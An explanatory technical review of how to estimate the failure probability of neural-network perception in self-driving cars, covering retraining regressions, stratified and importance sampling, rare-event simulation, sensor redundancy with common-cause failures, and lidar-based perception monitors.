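For some software changes, there is good reason to expect unconditional improvement. If a developer repairs a known fault and changes nothing else, the new version should fail only in encounters where the old one failed. The same applies to adding an independent safety monitor. Salako and colleagues still allow for doubt, because repairs sometimes introduce new faults, and suggest basing φ on how often similar changes have reduced reliability.

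There is no such subset when a neural network is retrained, because training can alter the network's response to any input and leaves no record of which abilities have changed. Suppose an old detector misses 100 of 10,000 pedestrians and its replacement misses 80. The new detector could find 70 people the old one missed but miss 50 the old one found. If many of those 50 use wheelchairs, the update has made the car more dangerous for them, even though it misses fewer pedestrians overall.

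Improving one component can make the whole car less safe. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested this in a driving simulator. They saved a neural-network driver at successive stages of training and ran each version through the same set of trips. They then replayed the recorded trips with a lidar-based monitor that could brake in the last two seconds before a crash. Further training sometimes made the monitor less effective, and could make the car with its monitor less safe even when the network by itself had become safer.

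This can happen because training may mainly remove the hazards that the monitor would have caught. For example, if a network causes 100 hazards per million km and the monitor stops 95% of them, 5 crashes remain. If retraining reduces the hazards to 40 but the monitor stops only 80% of those, 8 crashes remain. The experiment used a simple simulated car at an early stage of training, so it shows that such regressions are possible but not how common they are in commercial fleets. A developer therefore cannot calculate a new network's crash rate from its hazard rate and the monitor's old success rate.

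For a retrained detector, the old version's recordings may be more useful than its safety record. A developer can run the new detector on stored sensor data from hundreds of thousands of real encounters and look for dangerous misses, including any the old detector did not make. This tests the new version directly, without assuming it is no worse than the old one. The recordings must come from the right mix of conditions and from the same sensors, and the developer must not have used them for training. Each recording also stops being a fair test at the point where the new version would have braked earlier or taken a different path.

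## Can the probability be estimated with fewer tests?

Stored recordings and simulators let a developer test a new version without driving, but failures remain just as rare. In plain sampling, the tester draws N encounters at the frequencies of deployment and counts the share that end in a harmful failure. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, give the number needed for a relative error ε, which is the typical error as a fraction of p:

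N ≈ 1 / (p·ε²).

If p is one in a million, estimating it with a relative error of 10% takes about 100 million runs. That many runs contain about 100 failures, and a count of 100 random events typically varies by about 10. Three million runs without a failure would be enough to show, with about 95% confidence, that p is below one in a million, but estimating p requires observing some failures.

Faster methods make failures more common in the test than on the road and then correct the result for the change.

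### Choosing which images to label

A fleet can record millions of images, but someone has to mark the pedestrians in them before anyone can count how many the network missed. Stratified sampling reduces this work by dividing the images into groups and labelling more images from the groups where errors are likely. For example, a tester who can label only 1,000 images might group them by how confident the network is.

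| Group | Share of images | Failure rate | Labels, random choice | Labels, stratified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 90% | 0.1% | 900 | 500 |
| Unsure | 10% | 10% | 100 | 500 |

The tester averages the groups' measured failure rates, weighting each by the group's share of all images. On average, this estimate equals the true rate of 1.09%. The weights are needed because about 5% of the 1,000 stratified images are failures, more than four times the true rate. The standard error, the typical size of the random error, is 0.18 percentage points, compared with 0.33 for 1,000 images chosen at random. Random selection would need about 3,150 labels to be as precise.

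Adaptive sampling gives each image its own chance of selection and updates these chances as labels come in. In the simplest version, with fixed chances, the estimate from n draws out of N recorded images is

p̂ = (1/n) Σ I(xᵢ) / (N·q(xᵢ)),

where I(xᵢ) is 1 if the system fails on the image and q(xᵢ) is the chance of choosing that image in each draw. A failure on an image that was ten times as likely to be chosen as in a random draw therefore counts as a tenth of a failure. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is correct on average, provided that every image on which the system fails has some chance of selection. If the tester guesses badly which images are difficult, the estimate becomes less precise but remains unbiased.

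Dong and colleagues trace the use of these ideas for neural networks to two papers. Li, Ma and colleagues proposed stratified sampling methods in 2019. Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo introduced DeepEST in 2021, which tries to use the same labels both to find many misclassifications and to give an unbiased estimate.

### Finding faults or measuring their frequency

*Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares 15 ways of selecting inputs to label when testing classifiers of handwritten digits, film reviews and Android apps. The table gives averages for four of the methods, with 50 to 200 labels per test (125 on average).

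| Method | Inputs it favours | Misclassifications found | Error in estimated accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | About 16 | 2.0 |
| DeepEST | Likely misclassifications | About 43 | 22.7 |
| DeepGini | Those with uncertain predictions | 59 | 35.9 |
| DSA | Those unlike the training data for their class | 105 | 73.1 |

Methods that found more faults gave worse estimates of accuracy. Dong and colleagues call testing to find faults "debug testing" and testing to estimate accuracy "assessment testing". Debug testing helps a developer repair the system, but the number of failures it finds depends on how hard the tester looked.

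The result for DeepEST is misleading, however, because Zhang and colleagues appear to have used the unweighted accuracy of the selected inputs. In one digit test, the network misclassified 1.0% of all inputs and 27% of those that DeepEST selected. The reported error was 25.4 points, close to the difference between these two rates. The comparison therefore does not test DeepEST's own weighted estimate, though it does show how large the error can be when a tester leaves out the weights.

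An error of two percentage points is acceptable when estimating the accuracy of a network that is right 90% of the time, but it is far too large for harmful failures, which are so rare that 200 random encounters would almost always contain none. Selecting images by confidence also works less well for detectors than for classifiers, because a detector that misses a pedestrian may return no box and therefore no confidence score. The tester needs another sign of a possible miss, such as a pedestrian whose track begins in the middle of the road.

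### Estimating performance without labels

In *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling*, Becker, Weiss and Hübner (2026) use a single unlabelled image to estimate how well a person detector is working. They degraded labelled photographs in 17 ways, including blur, noise and artificial weather. For each kind of degradation, they measured the detector's recall, precision and false alarms at every confidence threshold. They then trained a small network to predict these measurements from the detector's internal signals.

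On new photographs with the same kinds of degradation, the predicted precision–recall curves were off by an average of 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.128 for always predicting the average curve. Combining 32 images from the same condition reduced the error to 0.044. More images hardly helped, because most of the remaining error was systematic.

Such a monitor could warn that recall has fallen in the current conditions, but an error of 0.044 is thousands of times larger than a failure probability of 1 in 100,000. It predicts average performance in a condition, so it cannot show whether the detector has just missed a particular pedestrian. Becker and colleagues tested only artificial changes to photographs, and real rain or glare may affect the detector differently. A tester could use the predictions to divide recordings into groups for stratified labelling, where bad predictions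 would make the estimate less precise but would not bias it.

### Testing the neighbourhood of known inputs

Another way to get more information from each label is to assume that it also applies to very similar inputs. Dong and colleagues use this assumption to estimate the probability of misclassification, λ, from many small regions called cells. They developed the method from earlier work by Zhao and colleagues, and both papers demonstrate it by classifying points in a square into two classes. The method has four steps.

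1. **Divide the inputs into cells.** A cell must be small enough for all its points to belong to the same class. The closest points of different classes were 0.004013 apart, so the group used cells 0.004 wide, which gives 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells.
2. **Estimate how often inputs fall in each cell.** The group placed a smooth bump over every data point and added the bumps together to get a probability density. The density at the centre of a cell, multiplied by the cell's area, gives its frequency, Opᵢ.
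3. **Estimate the failure probability in each cell.** The group drew random points from the cell, ran the classifier on them and counted the share it got wrong, λᵢ. If a cell contained data points of both classes, they cautiously set λᵢ to 1.
4. **Add up the cells**, weighted by frequency: λ = Σ Opᵢ·λᵢ.

The estimate for this example was 0.0049, while the classifier's error on ordinary test data was 0.018. The papers give an upper bound of 0.004899, at 97.5% confidence, and a variance of 0.000004. Their formula sets the bound at the estimate plus 1.96 times the square root of the variance, which gives about 0.0088. The printed bounds match this formula only if the figures in the variance column are standard deviations.

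Even 0.0088 is less than half the test error. The method assumes that the data follow the deployment distribution, so the test error is itself an unbiased estimate of λ, and the two figures should agree apart from sampling error. Zhao and colleagues attribute the lower figure to the classifier's robustness, since small changes to an input rarely change its answer. But robustness also means that if the classifier gets a point wrong, it gets the neighbouring points wrong too.

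A more likely explanation is how the group treats empty cells, which contain no data points and so have no known class. For these cells, the group takes the classifier's most common answer as correct. If the classifier gets 90% of an empty cell wrong, the method adopts the wrong class and records a failure probability of 10%. Apart from sampling error, voting never overestimates the failure probability of a single-class cell, because no other class gets more votes than the one chosen. A safety assessment needs to find the regions where the classifier performs very badly, but Dong and colleagues assume that it does better than random guessing in every cell. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption when such regions exist.

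The results for two further artificial datasets fit this explanation:

| Dataset | Test error | Estimated λ |
|---|---|---|
| Main example | 1.80% | 0.49% |
| Sparse data | 8.00% | 0.83% |
| Dense data | 0.79% | 0.52% |

The gap is largest for the sparse data, where more cells should be empty.

The bound also assumes that errors in different cells are independent. Independent errors largely cancel out over 62,500 cells, but neighbouring cells share the same classifier and estimated density, so their errors probably cancel less. The bumps in step 2 were 0.2 wide, fifty times the width of a cell, so the method could not detect sharp local differences in frequency.

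### From points to images

A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels consists of almost 200,000 numbers, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Dong and colleagues therefore train a second network to compress each image to 8 or 16 numbers, and estimate the frequencies in this compressed space. They convert randomly selected compressed images back to pixels and test small random changes to each one. Their estimate is the average of the resulting failure probabilities, weighted by the estimated frequencies.

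This weighting counts frequency twice if the images follow the deployment distribution, because common kinds of image already appear more often in a random selection. Suppose that two equally large regions of the compressed space contain 90% and 10% of the images. The rarer region should get 10% of the weight but gets only about 1%, because 0.1² / (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.012. The estimate is therefore too low if rare images are harder to classify.

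The method also assumes that all small changes within a cell are equally likely, but real images vary through lighting, dirt and movement. For CIFAR10, a set of small photographs, the earlier version gave an estimate of 0.234, compared with a test error of 0.085. This estimate mostly measures sensitivity to random pixel changes, which may be rare in deployment. The calculation took 6.7 seconds per cell, or about 43 hours for the 23,000 most frequent cells.

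Dong and colleagues applied the method to YOLOv3, a real object detector, on a simulated underwater vehicle and a small ground robot that recognised traffic signs. For the underwater vehicle, they simplified the problem by removing images with several objects and considering only classification. The method has the right overall form, since it weights local failure probabilities by how often those inputs occur in deployment, but it is still far from being able to estimate how often a detector would miss pedestrians.

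### Making failures common in simulation

In a simulator, the tester knows where every object is and can decide how often each event happens. Importance sampling uses this freedom to simulate dangerous events more often than they occur in deployment. If P(x) is the real probability of an encounter and Q(x) its probability in the test, the estimate from N runs is

p̂ = (1/N) Σ I(xᵢ) · P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ),

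where I(xᵢ) is 1 if the run ends in a harmful failure. The ratio P/Q is the weight that also corrects an unrepresentative test set.

Suppose a crash happens only if a pedestrian runs into the road (1 encounter in 1,000) and the detector misses them for a full second (1 in 1,000, independently). The crash probability is one in a million. The tester raises both probabilities to one half, so a quarter of the runs end in a crash, and each crash has a weight of

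(0.001/0.5) × (0.001/0.5) = 0.000004.

About 75 crashes should occur in 300 runs, which gives an estimate of 75/300 × 0.000004, or one in a million. The relative error is 10%, and plain sampling would need 100 million runs to match it.

This reduction in the number of tests depends on knowing what causes the crashes. Suppose that a low sun also causes a crash in 1 of 100,000 encounters, and that the tester leaves the sun at its natural frequency. There is a 99.7% chance that the 300 runs contain no such crash. In that case, the estimate would still be about one in a million, with an apparent error of 10%, but the true probability would be 11 in a million.

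*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with accuracy guarantees for a limited number of runs. Such guarantees are valuable because the usual error estimate may be far too small, but they apply to the probability in the simulator, not on the road.

### Searching for the dangerous cases

Testers rarely know all the causes in advance, so most methods search for them. The cross-entropy method, which O'Kelly and colleagues use, starts with a batch of ordinary simulations and ranks them by danger, for example by the shortest time to collision. It then changes the test distribution so that runs like the most dangerous 1% become more likely, simulates another batch, and repeats. Once failures are common enough, it estimates the failure probability from a final batch, using the weights P/Q.

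Adaptive multilevel splitting instead divides a rare failure into a series of more common steps:

p = P(D₁) · P(D₂ | D₁) · … · P(D_K | D_(K−1)).

D₁ might mean that the car comes within 5 metres of another vehicle, D₂ within 3 metres, and D_K that they collide. The tester simulates a batch of runs, keeps the most dangerous tenth, and makes slightly altered copies of those runs to start the next step. If each of six steps has a probability of one in ten, p is one in a million. If the runs were independent, about 5,400 per step, or 32,400 in total, would give a relative error of 10%. The altered copies resemble each other, so the tester would need more than that.

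*From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of industrial testing, reports that practitioners already use similar techniques, also called subset simulation. The practitioners named the large number of variables in a driving scenario as a key limitation.

O'Kelly and colleagues tested the cross-entropy method on a simulated 2-kilometre stretch of motorway near San Francisco. A car with self-driving software shared the road with five others, controlled by models trained on recordings of real traffic. They report that the method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain sampling. The table gives their estimates, for software that relied on lidar, of how often the time to collision fell to 0.14 seconds or less.

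| Method | Runs to learn the test distribution | Runs for the estimate | Dangerous events per million runs (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | None | 1,300,000 | 12.4 (3.1) |
| Plain sampling | None | 100,000 | 20.0 (14.1) |
| Cross-entropy method | 500,000 | 100,000 | 19.8 (8.9) |

The cross-entropy estimate is more precise than plain sampling with 100,000 runs, but this comparison excludes the 500,000 runs used to find which conditions to sample. Using all 600,000 runs for plain sampling would have reduced the standard error to about 4.5. For a second system, which also used camera images, the search took only 20,000 runs and the estimate took 50,000. Plain sampling would have needed at least 180,000 runs to match that precision. The benefit also grows as failures become rarer, since the number of runs needed for plain sampling rises in proportion to 1/p.

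Feng and colleagues reported much larger gains in 2023, with evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary testing. According to Mcity, the University of Michigan's centre for testing automated vehicles, the group trained the surrounding vehicles only on safety-critical moments and removed long periods of uneventful driving. Concentrating on such moments also helps limit variation in the weight of a run, which is the product of P/Q over all its steps. This product can vary wildly if every step is altered, but most of its factors are exactly 1 if the other drivers behave normally except at critical moments.

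The group tested a real car on a track, surrounded by simulated vehicles. Real sensors cannot detect a simulated vehicle, so the car's software has to receive it as computed data. Unless the testers also simulate perception errors, a test like this mainly measures the planner.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) estimates that Autoware, an open-source driving system tested at Mcity, crashes roughly once every 330 miles. That is about 1,000 times the average human driver's rate of 3 crashes per million miles. Plain sampling of Autoware would produce about 100 crashes in 33,000 simulated miles, enough to check the accelerated estimate directly. The same check would take 33 million miles for a system as safe as the average human driver.

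### Modelling the detector's errors

A tester can include perception in a simulation by feeding artificial camera images to the real detector, but the detector may react differently to them than to real images. Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022), in *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, replace both the images and the detector with a perception-error model. The model uses facts about an object, such as its type, its position and how much of it is hidden, to calculate the chance that the real detector would find it. They trained the model on YOLOv3's results for 37,498 objects in real KITTI images.

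In the simulation, a car follows another at 70 km/h, 15 metres behind, and the front car suddenly brakes. The rear car brakes only if the modelled detector reports an obstacle within 10 metres. In each time step of 0.05 seconds, the detector either finds the front car or misses it. The researchers compared several ways of choosing how often the detector misses, and repeated each experiment ten times.

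| Sampling method | Crashes | Estimated crash probability (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 of 10,000 | 0 |
| Detector misses half the time | 77 of 100 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴⁸ (0.5 × 10⁻⁴⁸) |
| Detector misses half the time | 748 of 1,000 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁴⁴ (2.2 × 10⁻⁴⁴) |
| Adaptive | 52 of 100 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ (3.8 × 10⁻¹⁵) |

The adaptive method is a version of the cross-entropy method that learns to make the detector miss more often as the cars get closer. The learning took about 1,000 additional runs.

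The second and third rows show that the standard error can be misleading. With 100 runs, the standard error suggested that the estimate was accurate to within about 20%, but ten times as many runs gave an estimate 18,000 times higher. Most of the simulated crashes included misses at long distances that weren't needed to cause the crash, so they had almost no weight in the estimate, and the sample didn't include the few crashes that contribute most to the probability.

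The adaptive estimate is more credible, since three different measures of danger gave results between 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ and 7 × 10⁻¹⁵. But nobody can check it by plain sampling, and its small size depends on the assumption that misses in successive frames are independent once the model's inputs are known. Those inputs predict misses only moderately well. Given one object that the detector found and one that it missed, the model gave the found object the higher score 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Other causes of misses, such as unusual paint or glare, may last for the whole encounter. If the detector missed one car in a million for the whole encounter, this alone would make the crash probability 200 million times higher than the estimate.

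### Searches that give no probability

Some recent methods simulate perception errors to find failures, but don't estimate how often those failures happen. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested the planner of a commercial self-driving truck with another vehicle cutting in ahead of it. They added random errors to the other vehicle's reported position. At 50 metres, for example, the error along the road had a standard deviation of 2 metres.

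In 2,000 plain simulations, the truck had no collisions, while a simple textbook planner failed in 40% of its runs. Two search methods, given 300 runs each, did find collisions for the truck. The first, adaptive stress testing, trains a program to choose position errors that make the truck crash, and 95% of its runs ended in a collision. The second, diffusion-based failure sampling, trains a generative model on the most dangerous errors found so far. Only 3% of its runs ended in a collision, but the errors that caused them were much more likely to occur than those found by adaptive stress testing.

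Both percentages depend on how well the search worked, so neither is a crash probability. The only direct evidence of crash frequency is the 2,000 collision-free runs, which put the probability in this scenario below about 1 in 670 with 95% confidence. The collisions found are useful for identifying planner failures. Of the nine found by the second method, the group classed five as planner failures, because the truck could still have braked in time, and the other four as unavoidable.

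*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) similarly trains a model to generate the perception errors that lead to collisions at an intersection. Such a model can show which failures are most likely given that a collision occurs, but estimating risk also requires knowing how often collisions occur.

### Do simulated errors match real ones?

Rare-event methods reduce the random error of a simulation, but they cannot correct a simulator that is wrong. In an example from Innes and Ramamoorthy, a crash takes 20 independent misses in a row, so a miss rate of 1% gives a crash probability of 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. If the true miss rate were 2%, the probability would be about a million times higher (2²⁰). Importance sampling could estimate either probability to within 10%, but the tester would still not know which miss rate is right.

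Innes and Ramamoorthy argue that realistic images are unnecessary if the error model fails as often as the real detector in the same situations. They tested their model on KITTI objects held out from training. This is a reasonable check of the miss rate for single objects, but it does not test whether the model's runs of misses are the right length. It also provides little evidence about conditions that KITTI's labels do not describe, such as weather and time of day. The model also leaves out false alarms.

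Warner and colleagues treat their random position errors as the largest that a sensor specification would allow, rather than trying to match real errors. They argue that a sensor that meets the specification should be at least as safe as the simulation. This sensibly avoids measuring every sensor, but safety depends on more than the size of the errors. A steady error of one metre for several seconds may lead to worse planning than larger errors that change direction from frame to frame. A limit on position error also doesn't cover missed vehicles.

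The traffic has to be realistic too. O'Kelly and colleagues write that their estimated probability is meaningful only if the model of traffic is accurate, and they cite earlier work that compared such driver models with real drivers on measures including collisions and hard braking. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) notes that dangerous events may occur at the wrong rate even when ordinary driving looks realistic, because the recordings contain so few of them. It therefore adjusts the frequency of human errors to match crash statistics, assuming that each kind of error causes crashes in proportion to how often it occurs. This can correct the mix of crashes between human drivers, but it provides no evidence about an automated car's perception.

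*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) criticises papers that report a failure rate without evidence that it reflects what would happen on the road.

A developer with a fleet can test an error model by rebuilding recorded encounters in the simulator and comparing the simulated misses with the real ones. Runs of fifteen missed frames may be too rare to compare, but runs of two, three or five frames are more common. If the real detector has many more five-frame runs than the model, the model's misses are too independent and its estimate of the crash probability is probably too low. Agreement on short runs is weaker evidence that the model is right, because cars the detector never sees may be too rare to affect the count.

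## Do several sensors multiply the reliability?

A single detector has one set of weaknesses, but most self-driving cars carry cameras, lidar and radar. Suppose a camera channel and a lidar channel each fail once in 1,000 encounters. If their failures are independent, both fail together in

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001,

or one encounter in a million. Testing also becomes much easier. A direct test of the one-in-a-million claim takes 3 million failure-free encounters, while testing each channel separately takes about 3,700.

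### Mobileye's version of the argument

Mobileye has designed its cars around this idea. In 2017, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues set a goal of at most one accident per billion hours from causes such as sensing mistakes. Checking that rate directly would require recording 3.3 million cars for a year. They proposed using three subsystems based on different technologies and deciding by majority vote whether a situation is dangerous.

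They did not assume complete independence, only that two subsystems make the same kind of error together at most c times as often as independent ones would. If each subsystem has a probability of at most p for a dangerous miss, and the same for a dangerous false alarm, the probability that the vote goes wrong is at most

6·c·p²,

because there are three pairs of subsystems and two kinds of error. With c = 1 and a target of one in a billion, p can be as high as 1 in 77,000. The group concludes that about 100,000 test examples could replace a billion.

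Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) describes a design with two channels, one for cameras and one for radar and lidar. Each builds its own model of the surroundings, and Mobileye ran separate development fleets to check that each could drive alone. Its chief executive, Amnon Shashua, compared the design to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone, which are unlikely to crash at the same moment. The company expected validation to take tens of thousands of hours instead of millions. On its current methodology page, Mobileye claims only that separating the sensors "increases" independence, but it leaves out the factor c when it gives the probability of missing a critical object as "the product of missing the object in each subsystem separately".

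The product also applies to only one kind of error at a time. Suppose each sensor misses 1 in 1,000 objects and raises a false alarm in 1 in 1,000 empty scenes, with all errors independent.

| The car responds if an object is reported by | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two sensors | 1 in a million | 1 in 500 |
| Both of two sensors | 1 in 500 | 1 in a million |
| At least two of three sensors | 3 in a million | 3 in a million |

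With two channels, a rule that nearly eliminates misses doubles the false alarms. A third channel allows the car to reduce both.

How often two independent subsystems fail together depends on how long each failure lasts, so multiplying their mean times between failures (MTBF) doesn't give the MTBF of the pair. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* proposes to reach an MTBF of 10 million hours with two independent subsystems of 10,000 hours each. Multiplying those two figures gives 100 million, not 10 million, and the unit is hours squared. If each failure lasts one second, the two subsystems' failures overlap about once in 180 billion hours. If each lasts an hour, as a dirty sensor might, they overlap about once in 50 million hours.

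### Common causes

Independence is the weak point of the argument. Suppose 1% of encounters are hard for both channels, each channel misses 10% of those, and neither misses any others. Each channel still fails once in 1,000 encounters. But both fail in

0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001,

or one encounter in 10,000, a hundred times as often as independence predicts. This is a common-cause failure, in which one condition makes supposedly separate channels fail together. The channels do not need to influence each other. It is enough that they find the same encounters difficult.

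In general, if f(x) and g(x) are the two channels' chances of failing in an encounter of kind x, and p_A and p_B are their averages over the deployment distribution, then

P(both fail) = Σ f(x)·g(x)·P(x) = p_A·p_B + Cov(f, g).

In the example, the product is 0.000001 and the covariance is 0.000099. The covariance plays the same role here as it did for errors and dangerous situations.

The formula comes from research on multi-version software, in which separate teams write the same program and a vote decides between the outputs. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported a test of 27 such programs on a million inputs. The programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had shown in 1985 that if some inputs are harder than others for every team, even teams that never communicate will tend to write programs that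 fail on the same inputs. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller added in 1989 that teams using different methods may find different inputs hard. The covariance can then be negative, which means the programs fail together less often than independent ones would.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make a similar case for different sensors. Bad weather affects cameras much more than radar, while irrelevant metal objects can confuse radar but not cameras. Fog, heavy rain and snow impair both cameras and lidar, but they expect the camera to miss objects and the lidar to report false ones, so a vote among the sensors would rarely be wrong. This argument is only partly convincing. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) note in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* that fog and rain also weaken the returning laser signal, which can make lidar miss an object at the same time as the camera.

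### How much dependence is too much?

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, express the dependence as a correlation ρ between the two channels' failures. If each channel has the same small failure probability p,

P(both fail) ≈ ρ·p + p².

A correlation of 0.01, which would be very weak in most fields, means that the pair fails at least a hundredth as often as one channel. Adding the second channel therefore reduces the failure rate by at most a factor of 100, however good both channels are. In the example of shared hard encounters, ρ is about 0.1 and the failure rate falls only tenfold.

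The assumption that c is fixed also fails if the correlation ρ is fixed, because c is roughly 1 + ρ/p and so grows as the channels improve and p falls. For Mobileye's p of 1 in 77,000, a correlation of 0.01 makes c about 770.

*Absicherung der Umfeldwahrnehmung von hoch- und vollautomatisierten Fahrzeugen* (Berk, Schubert and colleagues, 2018), a German paper on validating perception, calculates how reliable each of three sensors must be if two must confirm an object. Its illustrative target is one miss per billion hours, with time divided into half-second steps. The table applies the paper's model to several levels of correlation between the sensors' errors and adds how much error-free driving would be needed to support each requirement with 95% confidence.

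| Correlation | Errors allowed per sensor | Error-free test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 per 650 hours | 1,900 hours |
| 0.000001 | 1 per 3,100 hours | 9,400 hours |
| 0.0001 | 1 per 300,000 hours | 900,000 hours |
| 0.01 | 1 per 30 million hours | 89 million hours |
| 1 | 1 per billion hours | 3 billion hours |

Berk and colleagues expect sensors with different physical principles to be only weakly dependent, and argue that redundancy would then still greatly relax the requirement for each sensor. At a correlation of 0.01, redundancy relaxes the requirement by a factor of about 30, but the test is still far too long. Redundancy makes testing practical for such a strict target only if almost none of one sensor's errors coincide with another's.

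All the sensors must also be working. Berk and colleagues mention that a camera may be too weak at night, or a lidar too dirty, leaving only two sensors available, say, 20% of the time. If the car still requires two confirmations, it will miss an object whenever either remaining sensor does. With sensors that just meet the requirement in the first row, the car would then miss an object about once in 1,600 hours of driving overall, instead of once in a billion. The developer would have to restrict when the car may drive, keep the sensors clean and the road lit, or set much stricter requirements for each sensor.

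Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that proving the correlation between the channels' failures is low enough takes about as much data as testing the whole system, because both require looking for the same rare joint failures. In their most favourable calculation for German roads, a direct test of perception needs 1.5 trillion labelled frames. Two independent channels would reduce this to 52 million, but with a correlation of 0.01 the figure is 37 billion.

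### Measured dependence

Gottschalk and colleagues also measured the correlation between the errors of pairs of small image-classifying neural networks. On handwritten letters, the correlation was 0.71 when both networks learned from the same images and about 0.58 when they learned from different ones. Changing the networks' design or starting values made almost no difference. Each network misread about 10% of the letters, so a correlation of 0.58 implies that both misread the same 6.5% or so of letters, compared with 1.1% if their errors were independent.

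The group then trained networks to make different mistakes. Pushing them strongly to differ brought the correlation below 0.3 but reduced average accuracy from 91% to about 72%. In another test, the group gave five networks views of three-dimensional digits from different angles to roughly imitate different sensors, and the average correlation was about 0.25. These were simple tasks with high error rates, and the group cautions that the results do not transfer directly to cameras, lidar and radar.

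In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) ran seven full detectors on 2,000 camera images from a simulated town in CARLA and compared all 21 pairs and 35 groups of three. For each image, they calculated the share of objects that every detector in a group got wrong, counting both misses and false alarms. The last two columns below are calculated from their results. The share that two independent detectors both get wrong is largest when their error rates are equal, so equal rates give an upper limit for comparison.

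| Pair | At least one wrong | Both wrong | Upper limit if independent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n | 23.2% | 14.5% | 3.6% | 4.1 |
| YOLOv8n and RT-DETR | 27.5% | 9.6% | 3.4% | 2.8 |
| FCOS and SSD | 32.2% | 7.1% | 3.9% | 1.8 |

The YOLO pair, two versions of the same design, has the highest ratio of the 21 pairs. FCOS and SSD have the lowest, and even they are not close to independent. If the two detectors in each pair have similar error rates, the correlations are roughly 0.7 for the YOLO pair and 0.2 for FCOS and SSD.

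These ratios probably understate the problem for rare failures. If two detectors are each wrong about 20% of the time, they would both be wrong 4% of the time if their errors were independent and 20% of the time if they always failed together, so the ratio can't exceed five. For two channels that each fail once in 1,000 encounters, the ratio could reach 1,000.

Each additional detector helped less. The detectors in the best group of three were all wrong on 5.4% of objects, and those in a group of five on 4.4%. No voting rule could achieve lower error rates with these groups. Under a rule that kept boxes reported by at least half of the detectors, four detectors reached an mAP of 0.609, barely above the 0.588 of the best single detector, and adding a fifth lowered it to 0.559.

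All seven detectors used the same camera images, so the experiment does not measure what lidar or radar would add. Direct evidence on that question is scarce. In 2018, Berk and colleagues called for closer study of how errors in different types of sensor depend on each other. Eight years later, a review by Possenti and colleagues found that researchers had given little attention to faults that occur together. One testing framework introduced camera and lidar faults with the same environmental cause, and one benchmark added noise to both sensors at once. Possenti and colleagues have released software that adds 94 kinds of fault to camera, lidar and radar recordings and labels every affected frame. Researchers could use it to measure how often detectors fail together under a given fault, but they would still need road data to learn how often such faults coincide.

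### Estimating errors from disagreement

Data from a car with several sensors can also be used to estimate the sensors' error rates without human labels. Berk and colleagues treat the presence of an object as an unknown and record which sensors report one. Three sensors can produce 2³ = 8 patterns of detections and non-detections. A statistical model gives the probability of each pattern from the sensors' miss and false-alarm rates, and the analyst finds the rates that best explain how often each pattern occurred. A fleet can collect this data during ordinary driving.

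In a simplified example without false alarms, 10,000 cars pass, and a camera, a lidar and a radar each miss 1% of them independently. The lidar and radar both detect about 9,801 of the cars, and the camera misses about 98 of these. The analyst divides 98 by 9,801 and correctly estimates the camera's miss rate at 1%, without knowing how many cars passed.

Now suppose another 100 cars pass in spray so thick that all three sensors miss them. The sensors report nothing, as they would on an empty road, so the data do not change. The estimated miss rate is still 1%, although the true rate is now 2%. The analyst would expect all three sensors to miss only one car in a million, but they missed about one in 100.

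Berk and colleagues include parameters for dependence in their model, and state that its estimated rates are correct only if it represents the dependence adequately. They demonstrated it on artificial data, for which they knew the true rates. On the road, disagreements between three sensors show how often one or two of them miss an object, but estimating how many objects all three miss requires an assumption. An analyst can check that assumption by having people label a random sample of the recordings, including those where no sensor reported anything. Some objects that all the sensors missed at a distance will also appear in later frames, when the car is closer.

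### Perception monitors

A full second channel is expensive. Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues (2021) also doubt whether developers can make several channels that are both sufficiently different and equally good. Equal quality matters because the worst channel often determines how the car behaves. In *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving*, they propose a simple monitor that checks the main system's output in two ways.

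The first check divides the ground around the car into a grid and marks the cells where lidar points hit an obstacle. If the main system reports an object where no cell is occupied, the monitor flags a false alarm. If a cell is occupied but no reported object covers it, the monitor flags a miss. To allow for noise, the monitor enlarges each reported object by a safety margin, so it can overlook small position errors. With cells 0.3 metres wide and a margin of 0.2 metres (invented values), it is certain to detect only errors larger than

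√2 × (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.7 metres,

plus an allowance for uncertainty in the object's edges. The group aims to catch position errors of about a metre, enough to put a car in the wrong lane or a pedestrian on the wrong side of the kerb. Errors that place an object too close are harder to detect, but usually less dangerous.

The second check predicts each object's next position from its reported speed and direction. It flags an object that appears somewhere else, or that would have to accelerate, brake or turn faster than is physically possible. A sudden error in speed is easy to detect because it looks like an impossible acceleration. A constant error is harder to detect because it only shows up as a mismatch between predicted and measured positions.

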